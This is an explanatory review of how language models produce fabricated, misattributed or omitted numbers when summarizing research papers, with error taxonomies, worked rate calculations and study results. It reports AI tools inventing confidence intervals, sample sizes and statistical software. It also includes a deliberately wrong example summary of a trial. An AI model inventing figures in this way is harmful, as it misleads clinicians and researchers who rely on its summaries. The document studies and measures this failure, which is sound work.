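# Fabricated numbers in AI-generated summaries of research papers

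## What counts as a fabricated number, and how a rate is computed

A large language model learns from very large collections of documents to write text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. Researchers and clinicians use these models to summarize scientific papers, answer questions about them and copy their results into tables. Sometimes the output contains a number that isn't in the paper, such as a confidence interval that nobody computed, or attaches a real number to the wrong group or outcome.

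Many writers call both errors hallucinations, but the word has no settled meaning. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) examined 91 papers with the word in their titles, all from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Elsewhere the word covers any factual mistake, any departure from a supplied text, or even an answer that expresses doubt. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, 2025) prefers "confabulation" because "hallucination" implies sensory perception.

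Summaries can be judged by faithfulness, which means agreement with the source, whether or not the source is correct. If a paper misprints its sample size, a summary that repeats the misprint is faithful. Likewise, calling a number "fabricated" describes only how it relates to the source and doesn't imply intent to deceive.

### How an assistant reads a paper

Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that answered questions from scientists about their own papers, and described each step in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*. Software first converted each PDF into plain text. Automatic conversion tends to merge columns and garble equations, so the team corrected the text by hand. The software then split the text into sentences and turned each one into a vector, a list of numbers that places sentences of similar meaning close together.

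The software turns the question into a vector too and finds the nearest sentences. It adds key phrases from those sentences to the question and searches again, until it has sixty sentences. These go into a prompt with the question, the title and section heading for each sentence, and an instruction to rely on nothing else. The language model then writes an answer. The limit was sixty sentences because the model, Mixtral-8x7B, could take in only about 8,000 word fragments at a time. Newer models accept far more, and many assistants now give the model the whole paper.

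The assistant did not always follow the instruction to rely on nothing else. When asked about test results, it said that two methods differed by less than 2% in one comparison and by as much as 16% in another, but the differences in the paper ranged from 1% to 14%. Another answer referred to table 19 of a paper with four tables.

### Sample size, effect size and confidence interval

Suppose a trial randomly assigns 120 people to a treatment and 120 to a control group. During the trial, 18 people in the treatment group and 30 in the control group have a heart attack, which the investigators call an event. The paper reports the size of each group, the number of events in each, and one line of results: risk ratio 0.60 (95% CI 0.35 to 1.02).

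The sample size is the number of people studied, here 120 per group. The effect size is how large a difference the study found. In this trial it is a risk ratio, the risk of an event under treatment divided by the risk under control. The risk was 15% (18/120) in the treatment group and 25% (30/120) in the control group, so the risk ratio is 15/25, or 0.60, which means the treatment group had 60% of the control group's risk.

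With so few events, chance alone could have produced a good part of that difference. The 95% confidence interval shows how much room chance leaves. If the investigators repeated the trial many times and computed an interval in the same way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true risk ratio. For a risk ratio the usual calculation works on the logarithm. The logarithm of 0.60 is −0.511, and its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, is

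√(1/18 − 1/120 + 1/30 − 1/120) ≈ 0.269.

The interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the log risk ratio, from −1.038 to 0.016. Converted back from logarithms, it runs from 0.35 to 1.02. This includes 1, the risk ratio that means no difference between the groups, so the result is inconclusive by the usual convention. The treatment may prevent many heart attacks or none.

### The kinds of numerical error

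Suppose a language model summarizes the paper as follows: "The trial had 240 participants. 15% had an event under treatment, against 25% under control. The risk ratio was 0.60, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.86. There were 30 events under treatment." This summary contains two errors, which belong to different types in the following list.

- A fabricated number appears nowhere in the source, and no correct calculation from the source's values yields it. The limits 0.42 and 0.86 are fabricated.
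- A misattributed number does occur in the source, but for another group, outcome, statistic or experiment. The 30 events belong to the control group.
- An altered number is a copy with a changed digit, sign, unit or decimal place, such as a risk ratio of 0.06.
- A wrongly derived number comes from a faulty calculation on the source's values. Dividing all 48 events by 120 people instead of 240 would give an overall risk of 40%; the right figure is 20%.
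- An omission is a value that the summary should contain and does not. The true interval is missing here, and so are the 18 events.

The fabricated interval does the most damage because it lies entirely below 1, which makes an inconclusive trial look statistically significant. It also looks plausible because its limits are evenly spaced around 0.60 on the logarithmic scale, as the limits of a real interval would be.

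Three of the correct numbers, 240, 15% and 25%, are not in the paper either, but anyone can get them by adding the two groups and dividing events by people. They are derived numbers, and a faithful summary may contain them. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, make the same allowance in their automatic measure of summary quality. For example, if a source gives revenue of $1.2 billion for one quarter and $1.3 billion for the next, they accept $2.5 billion for the half-year. They also accept rounding and changes of unit, within tolerances that a checker has to choose. A checker that only searched the paper for each number would flag five of the seven in this summary. Three of those flags would be false alarms, and the checker would miss the misplaced 30.

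Helms Andersen and colleagues were stricter and counted a value as a confabulation if the tool had rounded it to the nearest whole number. This did not change their total, because the only case of rounding was in an extraction that also contained an invented value.

The types are not sharply separated. Neither an altered number nor a fabricated one appears in the source, and a number counts as altered only if the original is recognizable. Martin-Boyle and colleagues have one category for answers with the right idea and wrong details and another for made-up numerical data, and a wrong percentage could go into either. Many researchers use an older distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which add something that cannot be confirmed from the source. This distinction helps even less. In the example, the invented interval and the misplaced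 30 are both intrinsic because both contradict the paper. If the paper had printed no interval, the same invented limits would have been extrinsic.

A search for the value alone can catch an invented number but will miss a misattributed one, so it matters which type is more common. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) describes invention as more common. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite for papers by AI research agents, which are programs that run experiments and write them up. About four in five unsupported numbers in those papers were real values from the wrong place.

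### One summary, four error rates

A hallucination rate is the share of units that a checker judges unsupported. The unit may be a number, a claim, a sentence, a reference or a whole summary. For the summary of the trial, four reasonable choices of unit give four different rates.

| What the rate counts | Errors | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong numbers among all numbers | 3 | 7 | 43% |
| Wrong claims among all claims, with the interval as one claim | 2 | 6 | 33% |
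| Invented numbers among all numbers | 2 | 7 | 29% |
| Summaries with at least one wrong number | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Smaller decisions also change the rate. Alfaqeeh and colleagues exclude whole numbers from their count because most of them are years, indices or simple counts. Applying that rule to the example removes the 240 and the 30, and the misattribution with them, so the rate becomes 2 of 5, or 40%. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also exclude numbers that report a setting instead of a result, such as the "95%" in "95% confidence interval", which a careless count would include.

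An error rate can also count omissions. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) asked models to name each paper's authors and gave five formulas for the error rate. The formulas draw on three counts: matches (M), wrong items in the answer (H) and right items missing from it (U). The simplest is H/(M+H), the share of items in the answer that are wrong. Their main measure, (H+U)/(M+H+U), also counts missing items as errors.

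To apply the formulas to the trial, suppose a checklist asks for seven values: the number of participants, the two risks, the events under treatment, the risk ratio and the two limits of the interval. The summary gets four right and three wrong, so three correct values are missing. The plain formula gives 3/7, or 43%. The main measure gives 6/10, or 60%, because it counts each wrong value twice, once as an error and once as an omission of the correct value. Another of the five formulas is the harmonic mean of the error share and the omission share. Oddly, it gives a score of zero to an answer that invents items but leaves nothing out.

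In the authorship task the choice hardly mattered, because the share of wrong names and the share of missing names differed by only 0.007 on average. This is probably because a wrong name in an author list tends to take the place of a right one. Summaries and free-text answers can leave out a point without putting a wrong one in its place. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 75 questions about papers with no hallucinations or distortions but 68 omissions, most of them minor. Its error rate is zero or considerable, depending on whether omissions count as errors.

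Helms Andersen and colleagues counted an extraction with one missing value as a success and an extraction with several as a failure. By that rule, Elicit, a commercial tool for literature reviews, succeeded in 83 of 90 extractions. If a single missing value had counted as a failure, it would have succeeded in 80.

### Why published rates do not line up

Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues (2026), in *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, cite hallucination rates for medical summarization from 1.47% to 61.6%. This range is not a ranking of models from good to bad. The low figure is a share of sentences. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences of machine-written clinical notes, and reported omissions separately, at 3.45%.

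The same errors produce a much higher rate when counted per document than per sentence. If a share p of sentences is wrong and errors fall independently, a document of n sentences contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1.47% and twenty sentences, that is about 26%. Real errors tend to cluster, which would lower this figure, but it would still be well above the rate per sentence. Studies use both units, and others. *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems* counts an answer as hallucinated if it contains even one clinically meaningful false statement, while *AI in conjunctivitis research* divides the number of fake or inaccurate references by the total number of references.

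The definition of an error can affect a rate as much as the unit does. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, put 100 questions on orthodontics to five models and scored the same 500 answers in several ways. The share of answers with a hallucination was 89.8% when any citation that their software failed to verify counted as one, and 74.2% when only citations that a completed database search had failed to find counted. Errors that could change a patient's treatment appeared in 13.0% of answers. The differences between models also shrank, from a range of 73–100% on the broadest definition to 10–16% on the clinical one. Allaf and Ozcan defined clinical errors themselves, after the main analysis, and 45 of the questions contained a made-up product, protocol or reference as a trap. The percentages therefore do not estimate how often such models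 err in ordinary use, but they can be compared with one another because they describe the same answers.

Some schemes don't count every added detail as an error. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026) labels a claim that is missing from the original paper "neutral" if it is a reasonable detail and contradicts nothing. A wrong value that conflicts with the paper is a major error, but a plausible follow-up period for a study that reported none might be labeled neutral. Under a strict definition of faithfulness, both are fabricated.

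The rate also depends on who judges the summaries. In *CARE* (2026), which concerns medical summaries, annotators marked 22, 32 and 28 of the same 465 sentences as hallucinated, giving rates from 4.7% to 6.9%. Two of the annotators agreed on only 16 sentences. Automatic judges can be less accurate. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a verifier flagged 606 instances, and an audit confirmed 284 as true hallucinations. Another 235 were the verifier's own mistakes, and the rest reflected differences between sources or between versions of a guideline. A rate based on the raw flags would have been more than double the audited rate.

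*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) states that varying definitions make it difficult to compare models or datasets fairly. The scoping review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* covers 21 sources but does not pool their results, partly because definitions and outcome measures differed. Before comparing two percentages, a reader needs to know the unit of each, what counted as an error and how each study treated omissions.

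### What the model has in front of it

The reader also needs to know what text the model received. A model may have the full paper, as when Helms Andersen and colleagues uploaded complete PDFs to Elicit and to ChatGPT, which was then running GPT-4o, a model that has since been replaced. The model can then copy the right numbers, provided the conversion to text preserved them, and a wrong or missing value is a failure of the tool.

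Often the model has only the abstract, or a selection of passages like the sixty sentences given to the model in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' assistant. Suppose the trial's abstract gives the risk ratio without an interval, and a model that has seen only the abstract writes "0.35 to 1.02". A checker who has the paper will mark the interval as correct, while one who compares the summary with the abstract will mark it as unsupported, and both are right by their own standard. An omission is just as ambiguous, because the search step may never have passed the missing value to the model. Martin-Boyle and colleagues chose open software partly because, unlike a closed commercial product, it let them inspect each step and see whether the search had missed a passage or the model had misread it.

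A model may also be given no text and answer only from what it retained from training. Allaf and Ozcan tested their five models this way, without search or documents. Zhong and colleagues did the same with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all since replaced, supplying only a paper's title and year. On their main measure, error rates were above 98% for rarely cited papers and below 37% for the most cited.

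Models that are accurate in one situation are not reliably accurate in another. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested fifteen models on tasks that included answering from a supplied document, with a search tool and from memory. OpenAI's o3 ranked fourth when answering from memory (57.1% of answers accurate) but fourteenth when given a document (36.2%). Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1% with a document, 73.2% with search and 30.6% from memory. Scores are not comparable across the tests because Cheng and colleagues chose the memory questions for their difficulty, but the changes in rank are large. A low error rate from a study that supplied full papers is therefore weak evidence about a chatbot that has only a paper's title.

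## How a language model comes to write a number the paper does not contain

A value can change or disappear before it reaches the model, when software converts the PDF to text or a search step picks out passages. The model often writes a fluent answer anyway, and tends to supply a number where the sentence needs one.

### From PDF to text

A PDF records where each character sits on the page but often not which characters form a table row, so the conversion software has to infer the rows from the spacing. Suppose the trial from the previous section has a table with a column for each group and a row for each outcome, and the treatment group's cell for strokes is empty. A converter that skips empty cells will move the control group's value into the treatment column. Conversion can also turn 0.60 followed by a raised footnote mark 2 into 0.602, or lose a minus sign and so reverse the direction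 of an effect. A model that copies these values accurately from the converted text will still misreport the paper.

Values that appear only in a plot are usually lost when a paper is converted to text. The converter may keep the caption and axis labels, but the height of a curve at twelve months isn't text. Some models can estimate that height from an image of the page, but in a summary the estimate looks the same as a number printed in the paper.

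Few published tests cover this step. Schmidt, Finnerty Mutlu and colleagues (2025), in *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, reviewed 117 publications on extracting data from reports of clinical studies. Only ten described using PDFs as input, and 87 used titles and abstracts. The researchers also repeat a warning that conversion errors create a bias toward articles from big publishers, whose files are better formatted. Martin-Boyle and colleagues avoided such errors by correcting the converted text by hand, which few users of a commercial tool will do.

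### Passages that never reach the model

An assistant that searches a paper for relevant passages can miss the one with the number. It searches by meaning, and a table row that reads "18 30 0.60 0.35 1.02" has little meaning on its own. If someone asks how much the treatment helped, the search is more likely to return a sentence from the discussion about fewer heart attacks. Software may also split a paper into passages of fixed length, and a split partway through a table leaves the lower rows without column headings.

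A model that has only the abstract may also lack the number it is asked for, because abstracts leave out many results. Some papers never state the number of patients, as Schmidt and colleagues point out, and the correct entry is then a blank.

### Long inputs

Giving the model the whole paper avoids the search, but models also make more errors as the input grows. The largest test of this, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), covered 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and used 172 billion tokens. A token is the fragment of text a model reads or writes in one step, on average about three quarters of an English word.

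Roig generated the documents from a database, using templates, to know for certain which facts were missing. Some questions were about things that appear in none of the documents, and others were about details missing from a particular document. The fabrication rate is the share of these questions to which a model gave a made-up answer. The following figures use the setting at which each model made up the fewest answers.

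| Length of input | Models tested | Lowest fabrication rate | Models below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 35 | 1.19% (GLM 4.5) | 7 |
| 128,000 tokens | 26 | 3.19% (GLM 4.5) | 5 |
| 200,000 tokens | 11 | 10.25% (Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B) | 0 |

The median model invented an answer to about a quarter of these questions even at the shortest length. The last step in the table overstates the effect of length, because Roig did not test GLM 4.5 at 200,000 tokens. Comparing each model with itself is fairer. Qwen3 Next and GLM 4.6 both had a rate of 7.04% at the shortest length, but at the longest Qwen3 Next reached 10.25% and GLM 4.6 reached 69.53%. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the rate rose for 19 of the 26 models and fell for seven. All eleven models tested at 200,000 tokens invented answers more often there than at 32,000.

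A single research paper usually fits well within 32,000 tokens, so the longer inputs resemble a folder of papers. The rates also apply only to questions without an answer, so they do not mean that a quarter of the numbers in an ordinary summary are false.

Roig tested no closed models, but other tests suggest that input length affects them too. In *CorpusQA* (2026), a test of reasoning across large collections of documents, the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 80.19 at 128,000 tokens to 50.73 at a million. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested the newer Sonnet 5 and Gemini Flash. Their accuracy in recalling facts from the input held steady at first, but from 128,000 tokens it began to depend on the format of the prompt. At 512,000 tokens, format made a difference of 20.0 percentage points for Sonnet 5 and 6.7 for Gemini Flash. Both tests count correct answers, so a lower score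 may reflect omissions as well as inventions.

### Choosing the next token

At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one, and adds it to the text used to predict the next. The probabilities depend on the text so far, including the prompt, and on patterns learned in training. After the words "risk ratio 0.60 (95% CI", nearly every paper continues with a number. If the prompt contains the interval, the model will usually copy it. Otherwise the probability spreads over many plausible limits, and the model is likely to pick one of them, because few of the texts it was trained on stop at that point to say that the interval is missing.

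The first invented value then shapes the next. In the example summary, the false interval ran from 0.42 to 0.86. Once a model has written an estimate of 0.60 and a lower limit of 0.42, an upper limit near 0.86 fits the usual pattern, because 0.60²/0.42 ≈ 0.86. The model needn't do the calculation, since its training data contain many intervals that follow this pattern.

*MeasHalu* (Huang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the researchers' model assigned a higher probability to a plausible wrong answer than to the right one. A sentence in a paper described heating samples in a furnace at temperatures up to 798 °C, and the model had to name what the temperature belonged to. It gave a probability of 0.547 to "f", the start of "furnace", and 0.376 to "Samples", the correct answer, so it wrote "furnace". A model chooses the digits of a number in the same way.

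Huang and colleagues measured the model's uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Average entropy was much lower for tokens that gave a quantity or its unit (0.0071 bits) than for tokens that identified what the quantity described (0.1147 bits). Copying a number that is present seems to be easy for a model, but matching it to the right variable is harder.

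Removing chance from how a model picks tokens doesn't stop it from inventing numbers, because the invented answer is often the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. Users can control the element of chance with a setting called temperature. At zero the model always takes the most probable token, and higher settings give less probable ones a chance. Roig compared four temperatures in 90 combinations of model, input length and hardware. Zero gave the lowest fabrication rate in 42 of them and a higher temperature did so in 48, mostly by a small margin.

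### Filling in expected values

If a paper leaves out a value, the model's most probable answer is whatever similar papers usually report. Schmidt and colleagues found reports of models that made up participant numbers and guessed other trial details. The triggers they list include missing information, numerical data and values that a text only implies. Adding up the group sizes is a legitimate way to get a total, but the sum is too high for the final analysis if patients dropped out.

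Training on one kind of paper strengthens the expectation. In *Jointly Extracting Interventions, Outcomes, and Findings from RCT Reports with LLMs* (2023), Wadhwa, DeYoung and colleagues further trained Flan-T5, a small language model, on abstracts of randomized trials to list each trial's treatment, comparison, outcome and finding. They then ran it on a database of more than 650,000 trial reports, including some papers that the database had misclassified as trials. For these papers, the model produced treatments, outcomes and findings that were not in the text. Wadhwa and colleagues don't say how often this happened, and the model is old, but its training on trial abstracts had done little to prepare it to answer that a paper contained no trial.

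In a pilot test, Forero and Nieminen (2026) found the same behavior in chatbots, which they report in *Using LLM-generated tools to extract information about reporting statistical software*. They gave the free versions of four chatbots the database identifiers of five medical articles, without the text, and asked which statistical software each article had used. Two of the articles were narrative reviews, which discuss other studies, and had used no statistical software.

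| Article | Software used | ChatGPT | Gemini | DeepSeek | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative review | None | R 3.3.0; SAS 9.3 | SPSS 25.0 | R | R; SPSS |
| Narrative review | None | SAS 9.4; R 4.1.2 | SPSS 29.0 | None | None |
| Meta-analysis | OpenMeta[Analyst] | SPSS; R; Python; Stata; SAS | SPSS 25.0 | SPSS | SPSS |
| Randomized trial | SAS 9.4 | SPSS; SAS; Stata | SPSS 26.0 | R | None |
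| Animal study | GraphPad Prism 8.0 | SPSS; SAS; Stata | GraphPad Prism 8.0 | Stata | None |

Six of the eight answers about the narrative reviews named software, and four of those six gave a version number. Half of the twenty answers in the table include SPSS, which none of the five articles used. SPSS is a reasonable guess for a medical paper because it was the most common program, at 37.1%, when Forero and Nieminen later checked 1,740 articles. The pilot is far too small to give an error rate, and the article doesn't state which versions of the models it tested. For the main study, Forero and Nieminen replaced the chatbots with a program, written with the help of Gemini and Claude, that searches the full text for the names of software packages. Such a program can miss a name or misread a passing mention, but it cannot return a name that isn't in the text. Almost 9% of the articles reported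 no software, so an extraction tool has to be able to leave the field blank.

### Why models guess instead of leaving a blank

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Suppose a model's best guess at a missing sample size has a probability p of being right. Guessing scores p points on average and a blank scores zero, so even a guess with a 2% chance of being right raises the average score. If a wrong answer loses c points, guessing scores an average of p − c(1 − p), which is positive only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only if p is above 50%, and with a penalty of three points, only if p is above 75%. Developers who choose between versions of a model by its score on tests without a penalty will tend to keep the version that guesses.

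Training also encourages models to fill in missing numbers. In the first phase a model learns to continue existing texts, and papers state their sample sizes far more often than they remark that one is missing. Later phases reward answers that people or automatic graders prefer, and a full table looks better than one with gaps unless the grader checks the entries. A model also learns to infer missing information when it is trained on labels from people who did so. Schmidt and colleagues cite a project in which annotators inferred information that trial reports had left out, which made the labels less consistent. Instructions can counter some of this, for example by permitting "not reported" as an entry.

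Models differ widely in how readily they guess. In Roig's test, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B were about equally good at finding facts, with 91.47% and 90.18% of answers correct at 32,000 tokens. But GLM invented answers to 3.37% of the unanswerable questions, while Llama invented answers to 49.50%. The much larger Llama 3.1 405B still invented answers to 26.51%, so size doesn't explain the difference. Roig infers from these scores that developers have to train resistance to invention separately, but did not examine how the models were trained.

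### Errors late in a long summary

The length of the output matters as well as the length of the input. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had four small models, all since superseded, summarize documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They divided each summary into five equal parts and broke its sentences into individual facts. They then used an entailment model to score, from 0 to 1, how well the source supported each fact.

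In long summaries of 8,000-token Wikipedia articles, Llama 3.1 8B scored an average of 0.76 in the first fifth of the summary and 0.61 in the last. The last fifth scored below the average of the other four fifths at every input length. The drop was steeper in long summaries than in short ones. It also appeared in summaries of medical papers, where the score fell below 0.5 near the end when the model wrote 45 sentences about an 8,000-token paper. Mistral 7B, one of the four models, mostly showed no such decline.

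To check whether summaries simply get vaguer toward the end, Yang and colleagues compared Llama's summaries of news articles with summaries written by people. The human summaries' scores dipped in the middle and recovered, so the decline is not a feature of summaries in general. Their preferred explanation is that the model relies more on its own text and less on the source as the output grows. They measured attention, the weights that determine how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. Llama put nearly four times as much attention on the last sentence of its summary as on the first or the middle one, while Mistral spread its attention about evenly. This evidence is only a correlation in a handful of models, but the explanation is consistent with a remedy that helped. When Llama summarized the source in chunks and then merged the results, the score of the last fifth rose from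 0.64 to 0.75.

The scores are not error rates, because the entailment model compared each fact with only one piece of the source at a time. A correct statement that combines two passages, such as a total over two groups, could score low. Yang and colleagues also did not score numbers separately from other facts. Still, someone with limited time to check a long summary has some reason to check the end first.

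### Training a model to extract measurements

If training makes models guess, different training might stop them. Huang and colleagues tried this for measurements in scientific texts. *Quantitative Evidence Mining for Plausibility-Aware Biomedical AI* (2026) explains that a measurement has at least a value and a unit, and often also an entity, a property and conditions that affect its meaning. In MeasEval, a public contest from 2021, programs have to extract all of these. In the furnace sentence, the quantity is "up to 798 °C", the unit is °C, the measured entity is the samples and the measured property is the temperature at which they were heated.

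Huang and colleagues sort the errors that models make in this task into five types.

| Type | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Fabrication | Returns a value that is not in the text, or a string that contains no number |
| Out of scope | Returns digits that measure nothing, such as those in "Fig. 4" or "4S RNA" |
| Misclassification | Includes neighboring words that don't belong to the item |
| Inference bias | Carries an early mistake, such as a wrong entity, over to the property and conditions |
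| Role definition | Confuses the measured entity with the measured property |

The first two types concern quantities, the last two concern how a quantity relates to what it describes, and misclassification affects both. Huang and colleagues trained separately for quantities and relations, in two stages each.

In the first stage, the model imitated worked examples. For quantities, an ordinary program marked possible values in abstracts, and a language model checked the marks and wrote out its reasoning. This produced 20,000 examples. For a second set, a language model started from MeasEval's human labels and reconstructed the reasoning that leads to them. Huang and colleagues kept only the reconstructions that ended in the correct answer. For relations, the model learned to first find the sentence that contains the quantity and work from there.

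The second stage is reinforcement learning: the model produces answers, a formula scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For quantities the formula is a weighted sum,

R = w₁·format + w₂·scope + w₃·fabrication + w₄·misclassification.

The fabrication term subtracts points only when a program cannot read the extracted string as a quantity, so it misses an invented but well-formed value such as 0.42. The scope term is more effective against such values because it also penalizes answers that don't match the human labels. Without the scope term, the largest model's score on quantities fell from 0.849 to 0.739.

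These scores are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of extracted items that are right) and recall (the share of right items that the model found). On the full MeasEval task, the largest trained model, with seven billion parameters, scored 0.512. The winner of the 2021 contest, a combination of six models, scored slightly higher, at 0.519. The model that the trained model started from scored 0.171 at best. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.440 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.406, though both have since been superseded. On newer texts with unfamiliar units, the trained model led Gemini by a wider margin, scoring 0.578 against 0.462.

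F1 also falls when a model omits an item or draws its boundary one word off, so these gains don't measure invention alone. Precision is a closer measure of it. For qualifiers, the conditions attached to a measurement, reinforcement learning raised precision from 0.325 to 0.436 under lenient scoring and lowered recall only from 0.259 to 0.246. GPT-5 had higher recall (0.348) but lower precision (0.220), so the trained model omitted more qualifiers than GPT-5 but invented fewer.

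Its scores varied across the parts of a measurement: 0.848 for quantities, 0.455 for the measured entity, 0.442 for the property and 0.170 for qualifiers. Human annotators also agreed much less about qualifiers than about quantities, so part of the gap comes from the difficulty of the task.

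## How often summaries of papers contain wrong or invented numbers

Most tests of summaries don't score numbers separately, so a wrong sample size counts no more than a loose paraphrase. The best evidence on sample sizes comes from a newsletter for doctors, where models seem to have left them out more often than they invented them.

### Sample sizes in a newsletter for doctors

Physicians in Toronto started the free newsletter Trial Files in June 2023 to help colleagues keep up with randomized trials. As Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues describe in *Trial Files* (2026), a program finds new trials in five major medical journals and copies their abstracts, because most of the full articles are behind a paywall. An OpenAI model then summarizes each abstract in plain language, and a clinician checks the summary before the newsletter goes out.

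Zorcic and colleagues picked 96 abstracts at random and gave each to the model with two different prompts. The bare prompt was "Summarize this abstract". The structured prompt listed the trial features to cover and included an instruction to leave out any that the abstract did not report. One reviewer then compared the summaries with the abstracts. A feature counted as accurate only if the summary reported it correctly, so omissions counted as errors.

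| Feature of the trial | Accurate with the bare prompt | Accurate with the structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 44.8% | 85.4% |
| Study phase | 54.5% | 97.1% |
| Blinding | 59.7% | 92.2% |
| Comparison groups | 75.8% | 94.7% |
| Primary outcome | 84.4% | 92.7% |
| Patient population | 91.7% | 97.9% |

The sample size was missing or wrong in 53 of the 96 summaries with the bare prompt and in 14 with the structured prompt. Most of this improvement probably came from fewer omissions. Almost any summary of a trial mentions who the patients were, but a model may well leave out how many there were if the prompt doesn't specify what to include.

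Zorcic and colleagues don't separate wrong values from missing ones, but they report that four summaries (4.2%) contained information that was not in the abstract. If those four include every invented sample size, at least ten of the 14 failures with the structured prompt were omissions or real numbers from elsewhere in the abstract. They don't break the count of four down by prompt, so the test doesn't show whether the structured prompt made invented information less common.

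A second reviewer later checked 30 summaries from September and October 2025 for false or unsupported statements about seven features, this time without counting omissions as errors. One summary (3.3%) gave the wrong sample size, one misreported the primary outcome, and two misreported the comparison group. Between two and four of the 30 summaries contained at least one of these errors, depending on whether any summary had more than one.

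The two checks do not show that sample-size errors fell from 14.6% to 3.3%, because only the first figure includes omissions. Thirty summaries are also too few for a precise rate. The exact 95% interval for one error in 30 starts at the rate p for which one or more errors would have a probability of only 2.5%:

1 − (1 − p)³⁰ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.1%.

It ends at the rate for which one error or none would be equally unlikely:

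(1 − p)³⁰ + 30p(1 − p)²⁹ = 0.025, so p ≈ 17%.

The newsletter's models are also old. It began with text-davinci-003, moved to GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct in October 2023 and has used GPT-4o mini since February 2025. Sample size was the only measured quantity on either reviewer's list, so the results don't cover effect sizes or confidence intervals.

### The 45% figure

NeuronFeed's press report *New benchmark reveals AI models hallucinate in 45% of clinical trial summaries* gives a much higher rate, but the study behind it, Williams's *Faithful by Design* (2026), does not contain the 45% figure.

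Williams selected 200 completed trials from the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov: 146 on cancer, 34 on mental health and 20 on type 2 diabetes. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote three summaries of every trial, one for doctors, one for patients and one for insurers, for a total of 1,800. The models worked from seven fields of the registry record, including the number of participants and the results, and not from a paper. Their instructions were to use only these fields and to acknowledge missing data.

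A single annotator read 51 of the summaries and scored each on six aspects, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. The lowest mean was 1.55, for unsupported claims. The scores rate whole summaries and don't measure how much of the text is at fault, so they don't support NeuronFeed's conclusion that nearly half of the content was unsupported.

The mean limits how many summaries could have done badly. Over 51 summaries, it corresponds to a total of 79 points, 28 more than if every summary had scored 1. If none scored 3, then 28 scored 2 and 23 scored 1. If none scored 2, then 14 scored 3 and 37 scored 1. So between 45% and 73% of the summaries scored 1, meaning they had a clear violation. The lower limit happens to match the headline figure, but NeuronFeed does not explain where that figure comes from.

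An unsupported claim may not involve a number, and may even be true. Williams mentions summaries that explain how a drug works when the record does not. Numerical results were scored mainly under factual accuracy, which had a mean of 2.29. By the same arithmetic, between 18 and 36 of the 51 summaries had some fault in factual accuracy, which could be as minor as a small omission or imprecision. Confidence intervals and statements about significance were scored under statistical integrity, which had a mean of 2.73. At most 14 summaries had a fault in that category, and at most seven had a clear violation.

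For the full set of 1,800, Williams used an entailment model to estimate the probability that the record supported each sentence. The average was 0.160 for GPT-4o, 0.165 for Claude and 0.251 for Gemini. A sentence can score low without contradicting the record, because it may be neutral, meaning that the model finds neither support nor contradiction. Invented details can be scored as neutral, but so can a correct sentence that rewords a technical outcome for patients or points out that the record has no safety data.

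A neutral score is therefore not evidence of fabrication, and the annotator's scores support this. Across the 51 summaries, average entailment had almost no correlation with the scores for unsupported claims (r = −0.058, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Its correlation with the overall human score was 0.304 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.53).

The lack of correlation also weakens the study's other main result. When Williams gave the models ten related abstracts along with each record, average entailment rose by 0.0125. With 1,800 pairs of summaries, even an increase this small is statistically significant, but it doesn't show that the models invented less.

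### Errors per fact and per summary

In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues (2026) found that hallucinations made up 9.6% of the facts in an average summary of a prostate cancer paper (95% CI 6.5 to 12.7). Ten models wrote the summaries from the papers' titles and abstracts. The models ranged from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet down to a Llama model with one billion parameters, and all have since been replaced by newer ones. Five of the ten then split the summaries into separate facts and voted on whether the abstract supported each one. A fact counted as a hallucination if at least three voted no.

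The rate depends on how many of the five judges must accept a fact for it to pass. The panel agreed best with human experts when four votes were required. That rule rejects every fact that the majority rule rejects and possibly more, so it would have given the same rate or a higher one. The judges had also written some of the summaries, which may have made them lenient.

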